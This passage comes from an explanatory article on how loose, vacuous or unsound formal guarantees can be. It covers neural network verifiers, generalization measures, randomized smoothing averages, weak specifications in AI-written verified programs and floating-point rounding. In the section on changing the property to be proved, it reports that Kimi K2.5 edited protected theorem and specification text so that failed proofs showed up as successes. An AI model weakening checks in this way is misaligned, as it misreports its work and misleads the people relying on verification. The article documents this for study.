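| Networks from certified training | 60 | – | 27 / 11 / 22 |

Some instances change from year to year, so the improvement on CIFAR-100 is only a rough sign of progress. Both reports mention the idea of future benchmarks designed to track progress.

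An instance counts as "solved" whether the tool proves the property or refutes it. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the traffic-sign instances and received the full 100 points, but it solved all of them by finding counterexamples. No tool proved any traffic-sign property in either year.

The unsolved shares, on the other hand, overstate how often verifiers fail on ordinary images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, first removed images that an attack could break or that a simple CROWN-like method could easily certify. The remaining 200 instances are all ones that neither method settled. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them, with a limit of 100 seconds each, so most had been left unsettled because of loose proofs, not weak networks. Either could explain the other 75.

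In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances and received the 100 points, and nobody produced a counterexample. However, the benchmark's proposers had warned in 2025 that it may not expose unsound tools, because their filtering removed most instances that have a counterexample. ACT also gave some wrong verdicts on other benchmarks, so I would not conclude from its 100% that looseness is no longer a problem for vision transformers.

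The ranking also does not show whether tools fail on the same instances. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the literature. Of 2,500 instances on MNIST networks with ReLU nodes, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three tools that use graphics processors, but only 948 were solved by all three. An "unknown" from one tool is therefore weak evidence that the property is hard to prove. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, the three tools together solved 2,364 of 2,500 instances, but proved the property in only 102 of them.

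### A loose measure can still rank

Sometimes a user only needs to know how networks rank against each other. Suppose three networks have true errors of 5%, 6% and 7%, and a theorem gives bounds of 300%, 310% and 320%. These bounds are vacuous but rank the networks correctly. Another theorem might give much tighter bounds of 9%, 8% and 8.5% but rank the networks incorrectly.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures in this way, some of them terms from proved bounds and others rules of thumb. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, varying settings such as depth, learning rate and batch size, and stopped each one at the same low training loss. They checked whether networks with a higher value of a measure also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Their main score was Kendall's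 τ, the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. They also computed it while changing one setting at a time, because a measure that merely tracks depth could otherwise score well.

Many measures based on the size of the weights predicted generalization poorly, and some were negatively correlated with it. Sharpness measures, which come from PAC-Bayes bounds and describe how much the weights can move before the training error rises, predicted it best.

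*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a measure predicts if generalization improves or worsens when one setting changes. The test uses the worst case over many such changes and leaves out differences small enough to be noise. Every measure tested, including those that did well on average, failed completely for at least one kind of change.

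Gastpar and colleagues used proofs instead of experiments. Besides their result on estimates that use only the data and the model, they studied bounds that also take the learning algorithm into account. If an algorithm learns certain families of distributions well, no such bound can be tight for it on all distributions, at least when the model has far more capacity than the data can constrain. This rules out a universal measure, but not one that works under stated assumptions.

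Later work found that the measures can also be unstable. *Position*, the 2025 paper on fragile measures, reports that small changes to the learning rate or the optimizer can reverse whether a common norm-based measure rises or falls as the training set grows, while barely changing the network's actual performance. Users who want to compare two networks are usually better off with a test set.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared training methods by the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy each could reach. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 did not change which combinations were best. For one method, it reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

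### Averages that reward easy cases

Some reporting choices make a guarantee look stronger than it is. The best-documented example is in randomized smoothing, where each image gets its own certified radius. Many papers report the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an arbitrarily large average. It gives every noisy copy of an image the same label, so only the number of copies limits the radius.

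Take two equally common labels and noise with σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label, so it is wrong on half the images. The other is right on every image, with 90% of the noisy copies voting for the correct label. Sun and colleagues calculate these averages:

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | Right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
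| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of copies grows. With the usual 100,000 copies, the useless classifier reaches about 1.9, while the good one cannot get above 1.28.

The certified radius rises steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. Raising the correct label's share from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 76% on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods do worse on hard images than plain training with noise. They then achieved a record average radius on CIFAR-10 with a method that, among other things, removes hard images from the training set.

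Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the underlying model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those based the claim on the average radius alone.

### Other practices, documented and suspected

According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, researchers in certified training commonly tune their settings on the test images, and most papers do not disclose how the settings were chosen. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, results on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method they compared. Some of that drop may have come from having less training data, since they took the validation images from the training set. Tuning on the test images does not invalidate the proofs for individual images, but it makes the certified accuracy too optimistic as a forecast for new images.

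Most of these papers also report a single combination of clean and certified accuracy, which can make a method look better or worse than it is. With thorough tuning, an older method called CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over the best published results at radius 2/255.

Ladner and colleagues state that their tables omit a tool from a benchmark if it timed out on every instance. For example, ACT's developers list TinyImageNet among the benchmarks they entered, but the TinyImageNet table has no row for ACT. A reader who sees only the table cannot tell whether a missing tool failed or never took part. It is unknown how often researchers drop failed runs from ordinary papers without mentioning it.

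There is less evidence that authors choose radii because their method can certify them. König writes that researchers often create benchmarks solely to evaluate their own method, so they have the opportunity to do this. In one VNN-COMP benchmark on power grids, the proposers adjusted the size of the permitted changes according to whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best tools solve 99% of it. A robot's operator learns almost nothing from such a proof, whatever the reason for choosing that range. Image researchers have less freedom to pick radii that suit their method, because their field has standard ones such as 2/255 and 8/255.

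Capping a bound at 100% is common and often harmless, since no error rate can be higher, but it hides how far a method is from working. For the longest LoRA update on BeaverTails, the square-root penalty would be about 5.7, but Lamb and colleagues report the same capped value for it as for the shortest update. Dziugaite and Roy left their bound for random labels uncapped. None of these sources shows that anyone caps bounds to mislead.

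### What a full report would contain

Authors usually have most of the necessary numbers by the time they write the paper. A reader could judge the looseness of a guarantee from a report that gives:

- the exact property, the threat model or data distribution, the confidence level, and which version of the model the guarantee covers;
- the trivial value, and the bound before any capping;
- an estimate from the other side, such as accuracy under a named attack, simulated runs or test error;
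- separate counts of proved, refuted, timed-out and crashed cases, with the time limit and hardware;
- the number of cases before any filtering, and the rule for removing them;
- results across the whole range of cases, such as certified accuracy at several radii or the distribution of votes that Sun and colleagues recommend, and not only an average;
- how the authors chose the radius, starting set and training settings, including the choices that failed and whether they looked at the test data.

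## Guarantees that are tight but cover too little

A guarantee can be completely tight and still be useless because the property it covers is too weak. Engineers who verify computer chips ran into this problem in the 1990s and built tools that look for it automatically.

### Requests that never arrive

Chip designers use model checkers, programs that explore every state a design can reach and check whether a formula holds. A typical formula requires that an answer eventually follows every request:

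AG(request → AF answer).

AG means "at every moment of every possible run", and AF means "eventually, on every run". If a mistake in the design keeps requests from ever reaching the circuit, no request goes unanswered, so the formula holds and the model checker reports a pass, just as it would for a working circuit.

In 1997 Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh published an efficient way to detect such passes. The tool replaces part of the formula with something impossible and checks again. For example, replacing "AF answer" with "false" gives AG(request → false), which holds only if no request ever arrives. If this formula passes too, the original pass was vacuous.

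Formally, a pass is vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything without changing the result. The tool only has to try the replacement that makes the formula strictest, which is "false" for a requirement such as "AF answer" and "true" for a condition such as "request". If the formula still passes, it would pass with any other replacement, because the others make it no harder to satisfy.

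Beer and colleagues' 1997 method makes one replacement per formula and covers only a restricted class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea in 1999 to a much richer logic and to every part of a formula. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi made this more thorough check almost as fast as ordinary model checking and ran it on 588 formulas for 88 models. Of these, 470 passed, but 100 of the passes (21%) were vacuous. The 1997 method could handle 411 of the 588 formulas and flagged only 34 as vacuous.

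One of the models was a floating-point multiplier. The 1997 method found nothing wrong with its formulas. The thorough check made 24 replacements in a single formula, and 20 of the resulting formulas still passed. When Purandare and Somenzi investigated these, they found that the test environment never set one of the multiplier's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the exponent of a result.

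Some vacuity warnings don't indicate a real problem. In a model of the dining philosophers, the check flagged a good formula because a shorter one means the same thing. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman note that users find some warnings very informative and others meaningless, and propose a way to rank them.

Verifiers for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) use a similar check. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes adding "assert false", a claim that can never hold, to each rule. If the rule still passes, its assumptions contradict each other or the contract, so no execution reaches the claim. In Certora's example, a rule relies on a call that the contract always rejects, which leaves nothing to check. Certora warns that this check is a poor measure of how much the rules cover, and points users to mutation testing, which deliberately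 breaks the program to see whether any rule fails.

### Verified programs with nothing to verify

Language models now write programs together with machine-checked proofs. The specification of such a program usually has a precondition, which limits the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the required output. If the precondition contradicts itself, a verifier can prove any postcondition. A weak postcondition is a subtler problem. Take a function that should return the largest number in a non-empty list:

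| Postcondition | A wrong program that satisfies it | Its answer for [5, 3, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always return −1 | −1 |
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 | 0 |
| The result is in the list | Return the first number | 5 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Add up the absolute values | 15 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | No such program | – |

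The example in the second row comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often AI-written programs come with an empty specification. The study used an existing method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of the 164 short tasks in the HumanEval benchmark ten times. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved, for example, that the program terminates, but nothing general about its answers.

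Most of the programs were nevertheless right, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The postconditions were probably missing because the example in the prompt had none either. That example listed some expected answers, which Dafny assumes are correct when it checks the proof.

The paper's headline figure is even lower, at 1.9% of accepted programs with a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a good postcondition doesn't need such a reference and a useless one can have it, so the 94.7% is better evidence of empty guarantees.

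Their own system, VCG, rejects programs without this reference, but 124 of its 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (15%) on a second benchmark. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

Models seem to write weak (partly empty) specifications more often than completely trivial ones. *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failures of a model trained to write Dafny and found 60 weak specifications but only 4 trivial ones. Weak ones are also harder to spot. One trivial specification, from *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), states that a list's length is at least 0, which is obviously empty. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model that had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1 required only that the two numbers are not both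 even, which sounds reasonable but allows 3 and 6.

### A reference specification that "false" satisfies

Most benchmarks for verified programming, including the vericoding benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues released in 2025, give the model a finished specification, so they can't measure whether models write good ones. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 161 tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by human experts. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

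Thakur and colleagues wanted references that no trivial program could satisfy, because an earlier benchmark had specifications that a program could meet by always returning zero. They also wanted to avoid postconditions that restate the code. One task asks for a function that returns "true" if a list is a palindrome (reads the same in both directions) and its sum is at most *w*. The obvious specification is

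result ↔ (the list is a palindrome and its sum is at most *w*).

GPT-4o copied the right-hand side into its program, and the proof was then trivial. A proof like this is valid, but it provides no independent check, because any mistake in the formula is also in the program. (Sometimes there is no alternative. The specification of a checksum has to describe the exact calculation.) The benchmark therefore uses four separate conditions:

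- If the result is "true", the list is a palindrome.
- If the result is "true", the sum is at most *w*.
- If the list is not a palindrome, the result is "false".
- If the sum is more than *w*, the result is "false".

A program that always returns "false" satisfies all four. The first version was exact, but the rewrite omitted the requirement that the function ever return "true".

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports this flaw and flaws in 79 other references, about half of the benchmark. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. A program can satisfy one of the references by always returning −1, and another by always answering "YES". A third reference is missing brackets, so it requires a sum to be both odd and even, which leaves the specification with no effect.

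Other references are too strict, and some are impossible to satisfy. In 48 of the 80, the cause was a slip in the Lean code, such as a missing bracket or "P and Q" where the expert meant "if P, then Q". *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports similar slips in mathematics benchmarks. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the true answer would be negative, which can change a problem without raising an error.

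Weak specifications tend to go unnoticed because programs can be proved to meet them, whereas a specification that no program can meet makes the proof fail, and someone may investigate. Sosso and colleagues counted 81 flawed tasks, including one with a faulty auxiliary definition. Claude Opus 4.6 proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 tasks whose flaw weakened the specification, and for 21 of the other 64.

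The same audit suggests that current models can write good specifications for short tasks. Over three rounds of prompts, Claude produced a valid one for 159 of the 161 tasks. Claude itself judged whether they were valid, although the researchers inspected its reasoning. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, together flagged 77 of the 81 flawed tasks, so AI systems can also help find bad specifications.

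### Witnesses and wrong programs

You can show that a specification is satisfiable by producing a witness, a program that provably satisfies it. CLEVER's equivalence test doesn't require one. It treats two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both, which is automatically true when no program satisfies either. Claude produced two such vacuous proofs. Sosso and colleagues recommend requiring a witness for each specification, or proving equivalence separately for every input.

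Finding a program that satisfies a specification doesn't show that the specification is strong enough, because every program satisfies an empty one. To detect a weak specification, researchers look for wrong programs or answers that it accepts. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) scores a postcondition by how many defective programs it rejects, provided that it accepts the correct one. *VERINA* (2025) tests specifications on examples they should accept and examples they should reject. In one case, this exposed a precondition that was just "True", although the task had promised lists without repeated numbers.

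Vempaty and colleagues checked the preconditions and postconditions of 1,316 programs from VCG that Dafny had verified and that had passed their hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed these checks too. A program can therefore be correct and have a valid proof even though its specification also permits wrong answers.

These checks depend on the choice of examples. The requirement that two numbers are not both even looks correct until someone tries a pair such as 3 and 6. An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs flagged 18 of the 161 tasks, far fewer than the later audit did. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* gives a test that needs no examples, for specifications written before the system exists. It checks whether a simpler specification has the same meaning, which is the case exactly when every system that satisfies the original does so vacuously.

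A model can also change the property it has to prove. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited protected parts of the file, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem or rewriting the specification. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes until the researchers added a program that restored the original text. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), at least two researchers compared each function's conditions before and after the model's work and recorded whether the model had weakened them.

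### The classifier that is certified everywhere

The usual robustness specification requires only that a label be stable, not that it be correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label 75% of the time. With noise of σ = 0.5, randomized smoothing certifies every image at a radius of about 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, the certified label is wrong for 90% of images.

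Papers avoid this problem by reporting certified accuracy, but computing it requires the true labels, which the user of a deployed system doesn't have. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether an attacker has altered the input. An attacker who changes an image of a stop sign by more than the certified radius may get a wrong label with its own certificate, which guarantees that small changes to the altered image won't correct the label.

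Users can still learn something from a certificate if they know the attacker's limits. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.3, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.34. The original image then lies within that radius and has the same label, so any attack did not change the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but stress that real attackers need not respect the limit. For example, rotating a picture slightly can change many pixels by a large amount.

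The paper recommends that developers present certificates as limited assurances for a stated kind of attack, and use them as one signal among several when assessing risk. Developers should show certificates only to people they trust, because an attacker can use the certified radius to rule out places to search. The paper also asks researchers to compare the computing resources that different methods need, test on data closer to real uses, cover more kinds of attack, and write code that outsiders can audit.

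The usual specification can also be too strict. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that looks rather like a 6. A small change made the network answer 6, and the verifier α,β-CROWN counted this as a violation. The researchers reviewed 695 such violations for one MNIST network and considered the new label defensible in 79 of them, or 11%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For a CIFAR-10 network, they considered the new label defensible in 35 of 615, or 6%.

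### When a small proof is worth having

Cullen and colleagues agree with defenders of certificates that any proved improvement makes a system more secure, even if it leaves gaps. But they expect "security theatre" in practice, because people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. The paper supports this prediction about people's behaviour with arguments rather than measurements.

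The reply holds if the proof is one step in a larger argument and there is evidence for the other steps. Suppose a classifier is both correct and certified on 90% of the images it will meet, and camera noise stays within the certified radius 99% of the time. At most 10% of cases fail for the first reason and 1% for the second, so the label is right at least 89% of the time. For the constant classifier, which is correct on only 10% of images, the same calculation guarantees an accuracy of 9%. The 90% and 99% are themselves estimates, and an attacker who chooses the images or exceeds the radius would invalidate them.

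The steps also have to fit together. A proof about non-empty lists protects a larger program only if something else keeps empty lists out.

Some narrow properties are valuable even without evidence that a program's answers are right. An attacker may be able to use a memory error to take over a computer, whatever the program was supposed to calculate, so the proofs for the 123 software libraries remove a real danger. A Dafny proof without a postcondition is useful to an engineer who needs a program that always terminates. An engineer who also needs correct answers has to get evidence for them from tests or a stronger specification.

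## Whether tools called sound are sound in use

People who use sound verifiers put up with loose bounds and "unknown" verdicts because they expect every "safe" verdict to be true. Certified training also relies on a sound final check. But researchers prove soundness for an algorithm on paper, and users run a program on a computer. Three things can go wrong in between:

- The verifier's code may contain a mistake, so that it does not carry out the algorithm.
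- The verifier rounds its own calculations, which can push a bound past the true value.
- The verifier may correctly analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at almost every step.

### Planted counterexamples

A false "safe" verdict is hard to catch, because on difficult cases nobody knows the right answer. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no competitor found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

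Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test cases with known answers in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting attack elsewhere. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks could not find. A verifier that returns "safe" for any of these cases is wrong.

| Verifier | Type of network | False "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
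| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, with average pooling | 7 or 10 of 20, depending on settings |
| NeuralSAT | Convolutional, with average pooling | 4 or 10 of 20, depending on settings |
| Marabou 2023 | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |
| Marabou 2023 | Convolutional, with tanh nodes | 10 of 18 |

These three verifiers made no mistakes on the other types of network, and PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none at all. (Marabou 2024 could not process the vision transformers.)

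The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average, and auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if each window started where the previous one ended. When a network's windows were spaced differently, the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program.

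Competition organisers usually check verifiers against each other, but this check is weaker when the verifiers share a library. On some of these networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's false proofs. An absence of wrong verdicts can also mislead, because a verifier that times out cannot give a wrong verdict. On networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved only 25% of the cases without a planted counterexample, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

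### Wrong verdicts in VNN-COMP 2025

In the VNN-COMP 2025 report, Kaulen and colleagues count each tool's wrong results, each of which carries a 150-point penalty. They give two counts because the same counterexample sometimes violated the property on one machine but not on another. Under the strict count, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine. Under the tolerant count, it is also valid if it falls short of a violation by up to a millionth.

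| Tool | Accepted "safe" verdicts (strict) | Wrong results (strict) | Wrong results (tolerant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 19 |

The counts of wrong results also include cases where a tool reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample. The extra errors under the tolerant rule are all "safe" verdicts, since each tool's number of accepted proofs falls by as much as its number of errors rises. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because a counterexample that misses by less than a millionth does not violate the property.

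NNV's 19 errors look more serious. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, the strict ranking credits NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances must have both a proof and a counterexample. Neither tool lost points for this, and NNV came first on that benchmark. One of NNV's methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs. SobolBox's errors are less surprising, because its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound.

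Penalties for wrong results can cancel the points earned from many correct ones. CORA solved 11 of 12 instances in a benchmark on controller safety, but one wrong result reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. NeuralSAT lost 600 of the 1,120 points it had earned on CIFAR-100 because of four wrong results.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. A verifier can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. However, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that treat their own arithmetic as exact.

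In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested several verifiers on nine instances with known answers from a VNN-COMP benchmark. The benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. A counterexample exists only where every input is exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny rounding error can make a verifier miss it.

In the competition, α,β-CROWN had answered all 100 instances of this benchmark correctly. Tsao and Talbot switched off the attacks that verifiers run before attempting a proof and used α,β-CROWN's default proof method. On an ordinary processor, it returned "safe" for two networks that have counterexamples. PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a graphics processor. Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding, but their experiment cannot rule out ordinary bugs.

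Rounding in the safe direction can be slow. PyRAT rounds this way on CPUs, where it settled only one of the nine instances within five minutes. On GPUs it uses the PyTorch library, which offers no control over the rounding direction.

Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds safely on both kinds of processor. It pushes intervals through the network in both directions and keeps splitting the input range into smaller boxes. JET made no mistakes, but it settled only two of the nine instances, both by finding a counterexample. Since it did not prove any network safe, the test gives little evidence about whether its proofs would be useful.

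### The network that actually runs

A verifier with perfect arithmetic can still be wrong about a deployed network. Szász and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of three numbers. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. If the computer rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³, and the order of the operations changes the answer:

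2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

Each node in a network adds up many products. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. When many processor cores share the work, the order can change from one run to the next. Because rounding can make the sum depend on the order, a deployed network may have several possible outputs for the same input.

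Sound interval arithmetic does not always cover every result a deployed network could produce by adding the same numbers in a different order. If the verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, every step is exact and the result is the interval [1, 1]. This contains the true answer but not the 0 that a network could produce by calculating 2⁵³ + 1 first. If the verifier also starts with 2⁵³ + 1, it has to round down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives [0, 2], which is looser but contains both 0 and 1.

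Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the exact real-number result, whatever order the verifier adds in. They also prove that if the deployed network may add in any order, the verifier's interval misses a possible output for some inputs and orders. The same holds for CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotopes. A lower bound is safe if the verifier adds in the order that gives the lowest result, but the researchers suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. Sorting the numbers by size is not enough. Networks designed to exploit differences between the verifier's calculations and the deployed network's could mislead every verifier they tested.

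### What the repairs cost

Murray repairs certificates based on Lipschitz constants by adding an allowance for rounding. The usual test is *m* > *L*ε, where *m* is the computed margin, *L* the margin's Lipschitz constant and ε the radius. Murray's test is

*m* − *L*ε − *E*₁ − *E*₂ > 0,

where *E*₁ limits the rounding error for the original image and *E*₂ limits it for every image in the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace these terms, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. The error limits hold for any order of addition.

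The table gives certified accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic for the column "With measurements" and used the results to replace some of the worst-case estimates. ERAN is an older verifier based on DeepPoly that also accounts for rounding in the network.

| Data | Lipschitz, rounding ignored | Lipschitz, rounding included | With measurements | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, rounding included |
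|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (handwritten characters) | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

The comparison gives ERAN an advantage, because ERAN had to cover a smaller set of changes and Murray counted only part of ERAN's rounding error. ERAN still lost most of its certificates on three of the four datasets. It also took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

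How many certificates a tool loses by allowing for rounding depends heavily on the number format. Neither tool lost any in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic neither certified anything, so the sound guarantee was vacuous. This is a serious limitation because many large models run in 16-bit or smaller formats.

Murray's method works only for fairly simple networks, and its theory does not cover processors that depart from standard floating-point rules. A proof assistant checked the theory, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that implement it, so a coding mistake could still produce a false certificate.

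Another option is to keep the deployment environment constant. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if it always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding rules. The operator then has to verify the network again after any hardware or software change that affects the arithmetic.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a multiple of one fixed step. Adding them requires no rounding as long as the total stays within range, so the order of addition no longer matters, and the rounding error in each multiplication has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative but do not test it. The developer would have to convert the network and might lose some accuracy, because a fixed step represents very small numbers poorly.

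Proof certificates help catch mistakes in the verifier. When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network once. A proof-producing verifier also makes "safe" verdicts checkable by writing out a proof that a much simpler program can check. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, it also catches the verifier's rounding errors. But the proof may be long, since it has to justify every case in the branch-and-bound search, and it still describes the network as computed in real-number arithmetic. Existing versions work only with particular verifiers, and Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

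### Accidents and sabotage

Murray's experiments give the best indication of how much trouble rounding in the deployed network causes by accident. They used a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates with exact fractions, so the network's own rounding probably caused any false certificate. For ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the test images at the usual radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, found none, although it could have missed some.

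Coding mistakes are probably the greater danger in ordinary use. The pooling error did not involve tiny numbers, and it affected a common type of layer in two leading verifiers. Developers can reduce this risk by planting counterexamples in networks that use the same layers as their own, and by checking the verdict with a second tool that does not share the first one's libraries.

Rounding matters much more if an attacker supplies the network. Murray altered the weights of three networks to increase their rounding errors, then searched for false certificates at the usual radii. The search showed that 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10 were false, and the true shares may be higher. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not expose them. Murray's certifier, which allows for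 rounding, certified no images on these networks at the usual radii.

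## Giving up soundness on purpose, and saying so or not

Developers also give up soundness deliberately, usually because a sound version of their tool would be too loose or too slow to use. Some don't disclose this. The best evidence comes from program analysis, where experts have described the practice in print. Some AI papers make headline claims stronger than their methods support, but nobody seems to have counted them.

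Some deliberate unsoundness is harmless, such as the optimistic bounds used in certified training, because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

### Pretending that eval does nothing

A static analyser examines a program's code without running it. Compilers and bug finders rely on such analysis, and users generally expect it to cover everything the program could do. Some language features make that very hard, such as JavaScript's eval, which runs text as code. If the analyser cannot work out the text in advance, a sound analysis has to assume that eval could do anything, so after one such call it rules out almost nothing.

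Most analysers therefore assume that an unknown eval does nothing. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, write that they know of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that avoids such choices. They call these tools "soundy", because they over-approximate most of a language but deliberately ignore a few features that experts know to be difficult:

| Language | Features that analysers often ignore | What the analysis can miss |
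|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | Pointer arithmetic, jumps between functions | Changes to the program's memory |
| Java and C# | Reflection (choosing code by name while the program runs), calls to code in other languages | Much of the program, and side effects of the outside code |
| JavaScript | eval, code loaded while the program runs, data passed through the web page | Code that runs and data that moves |

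Specialists know about these gaps, but other readers may not. Livshits and colleagues complain that papers mention them only in passing, in a section on implementation or evaluation. A typical Java paper handles reflection "as in past work" and silently assumes that the program loads no new code. Other papers describe an analysis as sound except for some feature that nearly every real program uses.

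Livshits and colleagues want researchers to name the features these tools ignore, explain the general consequences, and measure the consequences for the programs they test. They don't ask researchers to make the tools sound. One way to measure the consequences is to run the programs and check whether the analysis missed anything that happened.

*Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) measures how much code 13 Android analysis tools miss. Each tool builds a call graph, a map of which methods (named pieces of code) can call which others. The researchers fed random inputs to 1,000 apps for five minutes each and recorded the methods that ran. The call graphs left out 61% of these methods on average, and at least 40% even in the best case. Tools with more precise call graphs tended to miss more.

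Some of these gaps were unintentional. Android often starts methods that the app's own code never calls, and the tools' developers had not modelled many of these hidden calls. But Samhi and colleagues note that papers on Android analysis often contain only a formulaic remark about soundness that gives readers no idea of the problem's scale.

### A sound tool with no false alarms

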